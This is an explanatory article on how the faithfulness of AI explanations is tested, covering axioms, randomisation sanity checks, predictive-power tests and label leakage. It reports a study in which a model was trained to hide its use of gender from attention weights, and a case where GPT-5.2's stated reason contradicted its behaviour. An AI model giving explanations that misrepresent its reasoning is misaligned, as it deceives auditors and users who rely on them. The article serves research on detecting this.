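# How the faithfulness of AI explanations is tested: six families of tests, their assumptions and their disagreements

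## What does it mean to test whether an explanation is faithful?

Many machine-learning models, including language models, turn an input into an output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output by reading those weights. Explainability is the field of AI research that tries to describe how such models work in terms a person can follow. The explanations it produces range from a highlighted word to a page of prose. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its output.

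Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model. In the United States, lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the regulator's official interpretation requires these reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored.

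Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, surveyed more than 110 explanation methods and found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers mostly define it case by case, through whatever test they use. Recent work still does this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's outputs on inputs similar to the original one, which is also what its test measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier definitions are mostly informal or tied to particular tests, and offers one with two conditions. "Agreement" requires that the explanation predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of a stated family of interventions. "Validity" requires that training has prepared the model for those interventions. An explanation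 that meets one of these two papers' definitions does not necessarily meet the other's.

### An invented model

A made-up model, simple enough to write on one line, helps to distinguish the tests. Suppose a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a review is from 0 to 1, is given the sentence "Truly great film, I love it". The classifier responds to only three words, and its scores here are invented, not measured.

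| Words present | Positive score |
|---|---|
| "truly", "great" and "love" | 0.95 |
| "truly" with either "great" or "love" | 0.95 |
| "great", "love" or both, without "truly" | 0.80 |
| "truly" alone, or none of the three | 0.50 |

Let *m* be 1 if the sentence contains "great" or "love" (or both) and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if it contains "truly" and 0 otherwise. Then the score is 0.50 + 0.30*m* + 0.15*tm*, where 0.50 is a toss-up. Either word of praise has the same effect as both together. "Truly" is an intensifier, so it adds 0.15 only when the sentence also contains a word of praise.

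Suppose two explanation methods each name a single word as the basis of the 0.95. One names "great" and the other names "truly". Either choice is defensible. "Great" is praise, and praise moves the model's output away from neutral, though "love" is also in the sentence and would have had the same effect. "Truly" has no effect by itself, but the final increase from 0.80 to 0.95 depends on it, and no other word can replace it. Even when we know the whole rule, it is not obvious which word gives the more faithful explanation, partly because naming a word doesn't specify its role. As Shanklin and colleagues observe, it can mean that the output depends on that word or that the word is enough to support the output.

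### Four forms of explanation

The two rival answers are rationales. A rationale selects a set of input parts, such as words, as the basis of the output. For an input with *d* parts, Shanklin and colleagues define it as a subset *R* of {1, …, *d*}, so "truly" is the set {1} and "great" is the set {2}. Importance scores are more detailed because they give each part a number for its contribution to the output. They form a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), which has six numbers for the example sentence. You can turn scores into a rationale with a simple rule, most commonly by keeping the *k* parts with the highest scores, but you can't recover the scores from the rationale.

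Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several ways to obtain the numbers:

- delete, mask or replace a word and record the change in the output;
- compute a gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in the word's internal representation;
- fit a simple, readable model to the original model's behaviour around one input;
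- calculate Shapley values, a device from game theory that averages a word's effect over the groups of other words it could join.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of explanation metrics, notes that different methods may return conflicting explanations for the same model and the same input. Explanations need tests of their own partly for this reason, and partly because their format may leave something out. A list of single-word scores, for example, cannot show that "truly" matters only alongside praise. Sun describes richer variants that score every pair of words, or pairs of whole phrases.

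A free-text explanation is a statement in ordinary language, usually written by the model itself, such as "The review is positive because the writer calls the film great." It may include information that is not in the input. Some systems produce the output first and then generate an explanation from the input and output together, some write the explanation first and predict from it, and others learn to generate both within one shared model. The order matters for faithfulness because text that a model writes after settling on its output cannot have helped to produce that output, though it may still describe the process correctly.

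Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to raise accuracy on multi-step problems, and its use as an explanation is a by-product. In Sun's notation, the model draws a reasoning text *r* from p(*r* | *x*), where *x* is the input, and then an answer *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). Because the answer is conditional on *x* as well as on *r*, the model can in principle reach it from the input directly and make little use of the written reasoning. The text may therefore not be a transcript of the computation, even though it comes before the answer and is available to the model when it answers.

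### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces or makes sense to its human audience. It varies with the audience: a diagram of how relevance flows through the layers of a network may be clear to an engineer and useless to a patient. Lyu and colleagues separate plausibility from faithfulness with two extreme cases. Let the "explanation" be a copy of all the model's weights. It is perfectly faithful, and no audience can make anything of it. Now ask the audience which features they would rely on if they had to make the prediction themselves, and hand their answer back as an account of the model. Nothing could be more plausible, and it has no connection with the model at all. Neither property, then, guarantees the other. (For the invented classifier the conflict hardly arises, because a copy of the model is a one-line formula that anyone can follow.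 It is size that drives the two apart.)

The gap between the two makes deception possible. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Pruthi and colleagues on attention weights, internal numbers that many people read as a measure of how much a model relies on each word. The experimenters trained a model to put minimal attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as the explanation would have found no sign of gender bias and might well have judged the model safe to deploy.

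An implausible explanation is no easier to interpret. If an explanation gives "the" and "a" the highest scores in a film review, it may be wrong, or the model may actually rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about heat maps over a photograph of a bird, where a person looking at the map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed.

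A model can contain information that it doesn't use. Lyu and colleagues cite Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who found in 2021 that language models encode features such as tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the task's labels. Finding information inside a model is therefore no evidence that the output depended on it, and a faithful explanation has to describe the information the model used. The explanation need not be useful to anyone, because Sun treats helping a person reach a goal, such as a better decision, as a separate property called utility.

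### Why a test is hard to build

We cannot check an explanation of a model's reasoning by comparing it with the reasoning itself, because nobody knows what that reasoning is. Dembinsky and colleagues name this missing ground truth as a main obstacle to evaluation. Sun concludes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy, since no one can observe the decision process directly. Sun adds that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that how to validate them remains an open problem.

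Many models' weights, and every step of their arithmetic, are open to inspection, but a record of the arithmetic does not settle which description of it counts as the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg express this difficulty by asking what a model's reasoning process is and how one could compare two such processes.

Most tests are weaker than a comparison because they check only a necessary condition, one that every faithful explanation must meet. Meeting a sufficient condition would guarantee faithfulness. For the invented classifier, one necessary condition is that a rationale must contain at least one word that affects the score. The rationale "film" fails this condition, while "great" and "truly" both meet it, so it can't be used to choose between them. Lyu and colleagues grant that an explanation method which passes many such tests earns more confidence than one which passes few, but no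 number of passes proves that a method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar asymmetry, in which a single counterexample can disprove faithfulness but a proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that faithfulness should not be judged as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies by leaving information out, so it will depart from what the model does on some possible input, and a determined critic will find one. If the standard is perfection, every method fails and the verdict is uninformative. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, either by model and task (a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or by region of the input space, down to a single input. They left the exact form of this scale as a challenge for the research community.

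### Three assumptions beneath the tests

If researchers cannot observe the reasoning, their test has to rely on an assumption that links what they can observe to what the test is meant to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests then in use and found three such assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. It also implies that an explanation that can make predictions itself, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful where its predictions differ from the model's.

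The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model. Two inputs that are much alike get similar outputs if and only if the model reasons about both in a similar way. Replacing "film" with "movie" in the example sentence leaves the score at 0.95, so a faithful explanation should stay much the same too. The assumption doesn't specify how similar two inputs have to be.

The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. If this is true, a tester can measure a part's contribution by removing it and seeing how much the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the assumption had already drawn justified criticism, and the invented classifier shows why. In a sentence without "truly", adding "great" raises the score by 0.30 if "love" is absent and by nothing if "love" is present. The contribution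 of "great" therefore depends on the other words in the sentence and can't be given as a single number.

The model and prediction assumptions are both "if and only if" claims, and one direction is much more secure than the other. It is nearly self-evident that the same reasoning on the same input gives the same prediction, but the converse, that the same prediction implies the same reasoning, is a substantial claim. Suppose a second classifier stores eight scores, one for each combination of the three words, and looks up the right one. Its outputs always match the formula's, so under the model assumption the two classifiers reason alike. A reader who thinks that looking up and calculating are different processes will reject that conclusion. The requirement that an explanation's predictions match the model's depends only on the secure direction, while the requirements that models with identical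 outputs, or similar inputs, receive matching explanations depend on the doubtful one.

### Six families of tests

Lyu and colleagues sort faithfulness tests into six families by procedure. In the table, a simulator is a person or a second model that tries to predict the explained model's outputs. An out-of-distribution input, such as a sentence with words deleted, is unlike those the explained model was trained on.

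| Family | What the tester does | What counts as success | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | Picks conditions for faithfulness, for instance that the explanation must change when the weights become random, and checks a method against them | The method violates none of them | Every faithful explanation really must meet these conditions |
| Predictive power | Derives predictions of the model's outputs on unseen inputs from the explanation, directly or through a simulator | The predictions are accurate, or more accurate than without the explanation | An explanation that leads to a different prediction from the model's is unfaithful |
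| Robustness | Changes the input slightly, so that the output stays similar, and compares the explanations before and after | The two explanations are similar | Similar outputs on similar inputs come from similar reasoning |
| Perturbation-based | Removes or alters the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, or lowest, and records the output | The output changes a lot when the top parts go and little when the bottom parts go | Input parts contribute independently, and the change is not a mere reaction to an out-of-distribution input |
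| White-box | Builds a task or a model whose correct explanation is known in advance, and compares | The explanation matches the known one | Success in the simplified setting carries over to real models |
| Human perception | Compares the explanation with what people mark as important when they do the same task | The two agree | The model reasons as people do |

In the name of this family of tests, "white-box" means that the answer is known. Elsewhere in the field it means access to a model's internals, and Lyu and colleagues also use it in that sense when they classify explanation methods.

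The families in the table rely on different assumptions. Predictive power tests, and the axioms that compare two models with the same outputs, rely on the model assumption. Robustness tests rely on the prediction assumption, and perturbation-based tests on the linearity assumption. The white-box and human perception families rely on premises outside these three. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude the premise about people, because they hold that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. With such different premises, the families are unlikely to always agree. Even tests that all work by altering the input can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

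Dembinsky and colleagues divide the field differently. They gathered 362 publications that introduce a metric or a variant of one, merged the metrics into 41 groups, and classified the groups by which of seven qualities they measure: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their word for faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. A separate five-level scale records how much a metric uses beyond the explanation itself. At the lowest level, the tester examines only the explanation and the input. Higher levels add, in order, the model's behaviour, changes to the input, changes to the model, and data or models built for the purpose. The review has no axiomatic class, on the ground that the label describes how a metric works rather than what it measures.

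An earlier synthesis, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), uses only four properties: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity, which means that explanations are equally good for different groups of inputs. It reports that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, so what one paper calls "robustness" another might call "stability" or even "fidelity".

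The taxonomy used affects what a test result means. Suppose an explanation changes sharply when "film" is replaced with "movie" in the input. Lyu and colleagues would classify this as a poor result on a type of test that researchers use for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues would classify it as a lack of continuity, which they treat as separate from fidelity.

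## Which conditions must every faithful explanation meet?

An axiomatic test rejects an explanation method for breaking a condition, or axiom, that every faithful explanation should meet. The test will reject good methods if a faithful explanation could break the axiom, and it will reject very few methods if almost any explanation can meet it.

### Axioms for importance scores

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated an explanation method's faults from those of the model or the altered data. Their axioms apply to importance scores measured against a baseline, a neutral input that stands for absence. For images, the baseline might be a black picture. For the invented classifier, it is a sentence with none of the three words that matter.

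Sensitivity requires a feature to have a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the model's outputs for the two differ. The plain gradient breaks this axiom. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its single input *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero, even though moving *x* from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A related axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

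Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. It implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two models that give the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so the model's internal structure should not affect the scores. Two established methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), violate this axiom. Both pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer and can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

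Lyu and colleagues do not accept that a faithful explanation must satisfy implementation invariance. They point out that different sorting algorithms return the same list by different steps, just as a formula and a lookup table can both produce the invented classifier's scores. If attribution scores only report how the output depends on each input, two models with identical outputs should receive the same attribution scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that attribution scores might otherwise carry information about the architecture. But if a faithful explanation has to represent how the model reached its output, the reader wants some of that information. Implementation invariance is therefore a reasonable rule for explanations of how outputs depend on inputs, but breaking it doesn't prove a method unfaithful.

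Sundararajan and colleagues designed a method, Integrated Gradients, to satisfy their axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x* and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example with the flat curve, the line crosses the sloping part, so *x* gets the full score of 1. Each of the many other paths from the baseline to the input gives a different method. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

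If a method may average over several paths, the axioms allow more than one answer. For example, take the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller variable all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values satisfy the same axioms but give each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

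### Two sets of scores for one sentence

A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the words could be added to the sentence. In "Truly great film, I love it", only three words affect the invented classifier's score, so there are six orders to consider.

| Order of arrival | "truly" adds | "great" adds | "love" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly, great, love | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
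| truly, love, great | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| great, truly, love | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| great, love, truly | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| love, truly, great | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| love, great, truly | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The averages sum to 0.45, which is the sentence's score of 0.95 minus the baseline of 0.50, so they satisfy completeness. A word's leave-one-out score is the fall in the output when only that word is removed. These scores are 0 for "great", 0 for "love" and 0.15 for "truly". They sum to 0.15, so they fail completeness. The missing 0.30 is the amount that either "great" or "love" can add without the other. Leave-one-out scores still satisfy sensitivity, dummy and implementation invariance.

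Shapley values rank "great" and "love" as equally the most important words, while leave-one-out scores rank "truly" highest. A tester who insists on completeness must reject leave-one-out, even though each of its scores correctly describes what happens when one word is removed. Completeness is a rule for dividing up a total, so a method that doesn't claim to divide the total can break the rule without misrepresenting the model. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend completeness particularly where people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium.

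Another axiom, polarity consistency, leads to the opposite conclusion. Lyu and colleagues take it from 2022 work by Liu and colleagues. It requires the sign of a feature's score to match the effect of removing the feature, so removing a word with a positive score should lower the model's confidence. The Shapley value of "great" is positive, but removing "great" leaves the output at 0.95. Under a strict reading, Shapley values can therefore violate the axiom, whereas leave-one-out scores meet it by construction. Lyu and colleagues consider polarity consistency a valid check, but caution that a sentence with a missing word may be out of distribution, which alone could lower the model's confidence.

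### Shifted inputs and free-text explanations

Kindermans and colleagues proposed that an explanation should stay the same if someone adds a constant to every training input and the model absorbs the change, giving the same outputs as before. Brightening every image by the same amount is one such shift. In a linear model *w*·*x* + *b*, replacing *b* with *b* − *w*·*c* exactly cancels a shift of *c*. The gradient is *w* before and after, so it passes. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, fails because its scores change from *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ to *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ). Integrated Gradients passes on this model if the baseline moves with the data and fails if the baseline stays at zero, so the outcome can depend on a setting that the user chooses.

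None of these conditions suits an explanation in ordinary language, which has no scores to add up. For models that produce both a label and a free-text explanation, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith proposed two conditions in 2021. Robustness equivalence requires the label and the explanation to be either both stable or both unstable under noise. Feature importance agreement requires the input words that matter for the label to matter for generating the explanation too. Lyu and colleagues find both conditions reasonable but note that the second is circular, because its test measures word importance with gradient methods whose own faithfulness is in doubt. Both conditions also concern the link between the label and the text rather than the content of the text, so a model could use the word "great" both to choose its label and to write "The review is positive because it is short", and still satisfy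 them.

### Randomising the model

An explanation method that ignores the model cannot be faithful to it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea for saliency maps, which display importance scores for the pixels of an image. They caution that the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using any model, looks strikingly like that of several popular saliency methods.

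For the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this for Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and for smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. For the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing images and trained new networks until each fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared each new network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

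The plain gradient passed this check, although it breaks the sensitivity axiom. GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers had random weights. Integrated Gradients, which was built to satisfy the sensitivity axiom, got a mixed result that depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores no longer matched, and the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

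Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce these failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network's map and the correct map for a trained network might both highlight it, and the maps would match without any flaw in the method. They devised tasks where the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso's group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Both it and the plain gradient passed on these tasks. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that the original failure need not mean that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the model. Yona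 and Greenfeld suspect that the condition, when tested carefully, is too weak to separate existing methods.

Using the degree of change to rank methods causes further trouble. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the rankings with those from a test that blurs the regions with the highest scores and records the fall in the model's output. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods on the blurring test and worse under weight randomisation. Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the gap:

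- The usual measure of similarity between maps is low whenever the maps are uncorrelated. A method that returns pure noise therefore gets an excellent mark, and gradients in deep networks resemble noise.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should ignore the lake both before and after.

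They conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but cannot rank two methods that both pass. Neither they nor Yona and Greenfeld dispute the underlying axiom that an explanation should depend on the model.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before the comparison, and randomises the network's layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse once the averaging removed some of their noise. The widest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one image network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

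Their "efficient" version drops the similarity measure and calculates (ξ(*ê*) − ξ(*e*)) / ξ(*e*), where *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map after full randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which measures how disordered they are. A method that returned pure noise would score about zero, because its maps would be equally disordered before and after randomisation. This version adds the assumption that a faithful map of a random network will be more disordered than a map of a trained one.

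### Violations among equally accurate models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested explanations on working models, which are closer to what people deploy than random networks are. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may rely on different features. They started with 85 candidate models for each dataset and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for Californian house prices and 27 for red wine quality. They explained each model with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. They then shifted the value of one feature at a time and checked five expectations. The table shows how often the results violated each one.

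| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature with the highest score affects the output more than the one with the lowest | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
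| Features with scores near zero have little effect on the output or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores usually distinguished the most influential feature from the least influential, but their sizes were a poor guide to the sizes of the effects. The high rates in the third row are based on at most 12% of model pairs, because most pairs had the same top feature. On the wine dataset, LIME gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models. They used only 50 test inputs per dataset. They treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of failure, since a feature with a low score may still matter in combination with others.

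Such violations can occur even without estimation error. The Shapley values for the invented classifier are exact, and they rank "great" above "truly" even though removing "great" has no effect and removing "truly" lowers the classifier's output by 0.15.

### What the axioms do not guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result about this gap for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if features do not interact, each one's score is the same as if the method had considered it alone. Suppose a user wants to infer from the scores how the model would behave if the input were different. If the class of models is at least "mildly rich", the user is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing without strong further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. The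 result also applies to using scores to work out what an applicant should change to get a different decision, or to detect whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Very simple models fall outside the main theorem, but even for them the scores lead to wrong inferences with significant probability.

A second invented classifier starts with a score of 0.50 and adds 0.175 if "great" is present, 0.175 if "love" is present and 0.10 if "truly" is present. It gives the example sentence the same score as the original classifier, 0.95, and the same Shapley values. Removing "great" lowers the second classifier's score to 0.775 but leaves the original's at 0.95. Someone who has only the Shapley values cannot tell what removing "great" would do, because either classifier could have produced them. If they also knew that the model adds up separate contributions, they could calculate the exact effect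 from the Shapley values.

The theorem shows that a method can satisfy attractive axioms and still leave its user unable to predict what the model will do. The scores are still correct, since 0.175 is the average contribution of "great" in both models.

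## Does the explanation help an observer predict what the model will do?

A reader could not predict from the Shapley values what deleting "great" would do, and predictive power tests check for this kind of failure. In these tests, the simulator, a person or a second model, predicts what the explained model will output on other inputs, whether or not that output is correct. A faithful explanation of a poor model should therefore help the simulator predict the model's mistakes.

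A common version of the test has five steps:

1. Record the model's output on one input and collect an explanation of it.
2. Choose other inputs, usually altered versions of the first.
3. Have the simulator predict the model's outputs on them without the explanation.
4. Have it predict them again with the explanation.
5. Run the model on the same inputs and score both sets of predictions.

The simulatability gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

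normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Simulators predicted the outputs of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, with 70.4% accuracy without its explanations and 81.2% with them. The gain is 10.8 percentage points out of a possible 29.6, so the normalised gain is 36.5%. A negative value means the explanations misled the simulators. Dividing by the possible gain makes easy and hard tasks easier to compare, but if accuracy without explanations is already close to 100%, a few chance errors can change the result a lot.

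### Four probes of the invented classifier

Suppose the invented classifier's output counts as "positive" when its score is above 0.6. The simulator is given the output for "Truly great film, I love it", which is positive, and must predict the output after each of four deletions. Without an explanation, it always predicts "positive". With the explanation "because of 'great'", it predicts "positive" only if "great" is still in the sentence. With "because of 'great' or 'love'", it predicts "positive" only if at least one of those words remains.

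| Words deleted | Score | Actual output | No explanation | "Great" | "Great" or "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.95 | positive | positive | not positive | positive |
| "love" | 0.95 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| "great" and "love" | 0.50 | not positive | positive | not positive | not positive |
| "truly" | 0.80 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Correct predictions | | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

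Given "Because of 'great'", the observer corrects one wrong guess but makes a new one, so the gain is zero. "Because of 'great' or 'love'" has a gain of 0.25, the largest possible here, and a normalised gain of 1. The scores differ only because of the top row, where the tester deleted "great" alone. Without that row, both explanations would have scored 3 of 3, against 2 of 3 for guessing, and a partly wrong explanation would have got full marks.

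The ranking also depends on the cut-off. "Because of 'truly'" gets 2 of 4 because deleting "truly" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, which is still positive. With a cut-off of 0.9, that deletion would change the output, so "truly" would get 3 of 4 and "great" 2 of 4. The two would swap places without any change in the classifier's scores.

The test cannot distinguish the formula from the lookup table with the same scores, whatever the probes or cut-off, because any given explanation gets the same mark for both.

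### Who makes the prediction

The most direct approach uses no outside simulator. If the explanation is a decision tree, the tester runs it on the new input. Importance scores need an extra rule to turn them into a prediction. In 2021, Ye, Nair and Durrett combined the scores into a single number and compared it with a threshold. Lyu and colleagues consider this approach the most rigorous, because no simulator adds its own knowledge. But the tester still has to choose the rule. In the example above, "because of 'great'" meant that the output is positive only if "great" is present. If a tester took it to mean that "great" is enough for a positive output, they would have no prediction for the two sentences without it.

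A second model can make thousands of predictions cheaply, but Lyu and colleagues warn that a powerful simulator can learn to predict the labels by itself, which leaves little for the explanation to add. Simulators also have biases. In *A Positive Case*, they predicted change too often. When the explained model's output stayed the same, simulators without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the simulator. Explanations cut this to 12% to 20%. Part of the gain may therefore come from making simulators predict change less often, which an explanation could do without identifying the right features. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe the opposite bias, in which a simulator just repeats the model's original answer.

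Hong and Roth also tested people, the intended audience of most explanations. They chose 50 yes-or-no questions, each with seven altered versions, and asked participants to predict what a "robot" would answer rather than what they believed. The robot was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and its explanations made participants' predictions more accurate. People may do badly on such a test simply because the explanation is hard to follow, so the result partly measures plausibility.

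### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can help a simulator just by revealing the output, a problem known as label leakage. Lyu and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If an explanation contains "not", the label is very likely "contradiction", so a simulator can guess the label without learning how the model decides. In the extreme case, the explanation is the label itself. Testers can remove obvious cues before showing explanations to people, but a model acting as the simulator may use cues that people don't notice, such as a punctuation mark.

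In leakage-adjusted simulatability, which Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020, the tester first gives the simulator the explanation without the input. If the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The tester then calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two gains with equal weight. If 90 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.20, while the other 10 have an average gain of −0.10, the ordinary gain is 0.17 and the adjusted gain is 0.05. The adjustment limits the influence of leaking explanations without discarding them, which is sensible because a good explanation may also make the output obvious.

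In 2022, Pruthi and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher model using the teacher's explanations. At test time the student receives only the input, so no explanation can leak the answer. The result applies to a whole set of explanations rather than any single one, and it depends on how well the student can learn from them.

REV, a 2023 metric by Chen and colleagues, compares a free-text explanation with an empty one that only restates the input and the label. It measures how much more confidently an evaluator model predicts the label when it is given both explanations than when it is given the empty one alone. An explanation such as "The review is positive because it is positive" should score close to zero.

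Testing on altered inputs prevents the simplest kind of leakage. In *A Positive Case*, the simulator is given the model's original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that only repeats this answer adds nothing. An explanation can still give away facts that answer the altered question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, paired questions about the same Wikipedia passage. A simulator had to predict a model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation of its answer to the other. In one case, the question to predict was about the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage doesn't mention this office, and the simulator correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer". The explanation helped by supplying a fact about the passage that any careful reader could have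 supplied.

### Gains on records and dilemmas

*A Positive Case* tested 18 language models on decisions with two possible answers. Six of its seven datasets contain records of people, such as patients, employees or bank customers. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a car should spare. Each altered input was another case from the same dataset, and each altered record differed from the original in at most two features. The test used 1,000 pairs of inputs per dataset and five simulators.

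On average, each of the 18 models' explanations raised the observer's accuracy in predicting the model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). The normalised gain also varied between datasets, from 6% on Moral Machines to 43% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations were worse than none. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had a normalised gain of −30% on Moral Machines.

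In one of the failures, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. For ten selected models, all five simulators were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases despite having the explanation. *A Positive Case* calls these explanations highly misleading, although the count can include cases that the simulators would also have got wrong without the explanation.

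Models sometimes answer the same question differently from run to run, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

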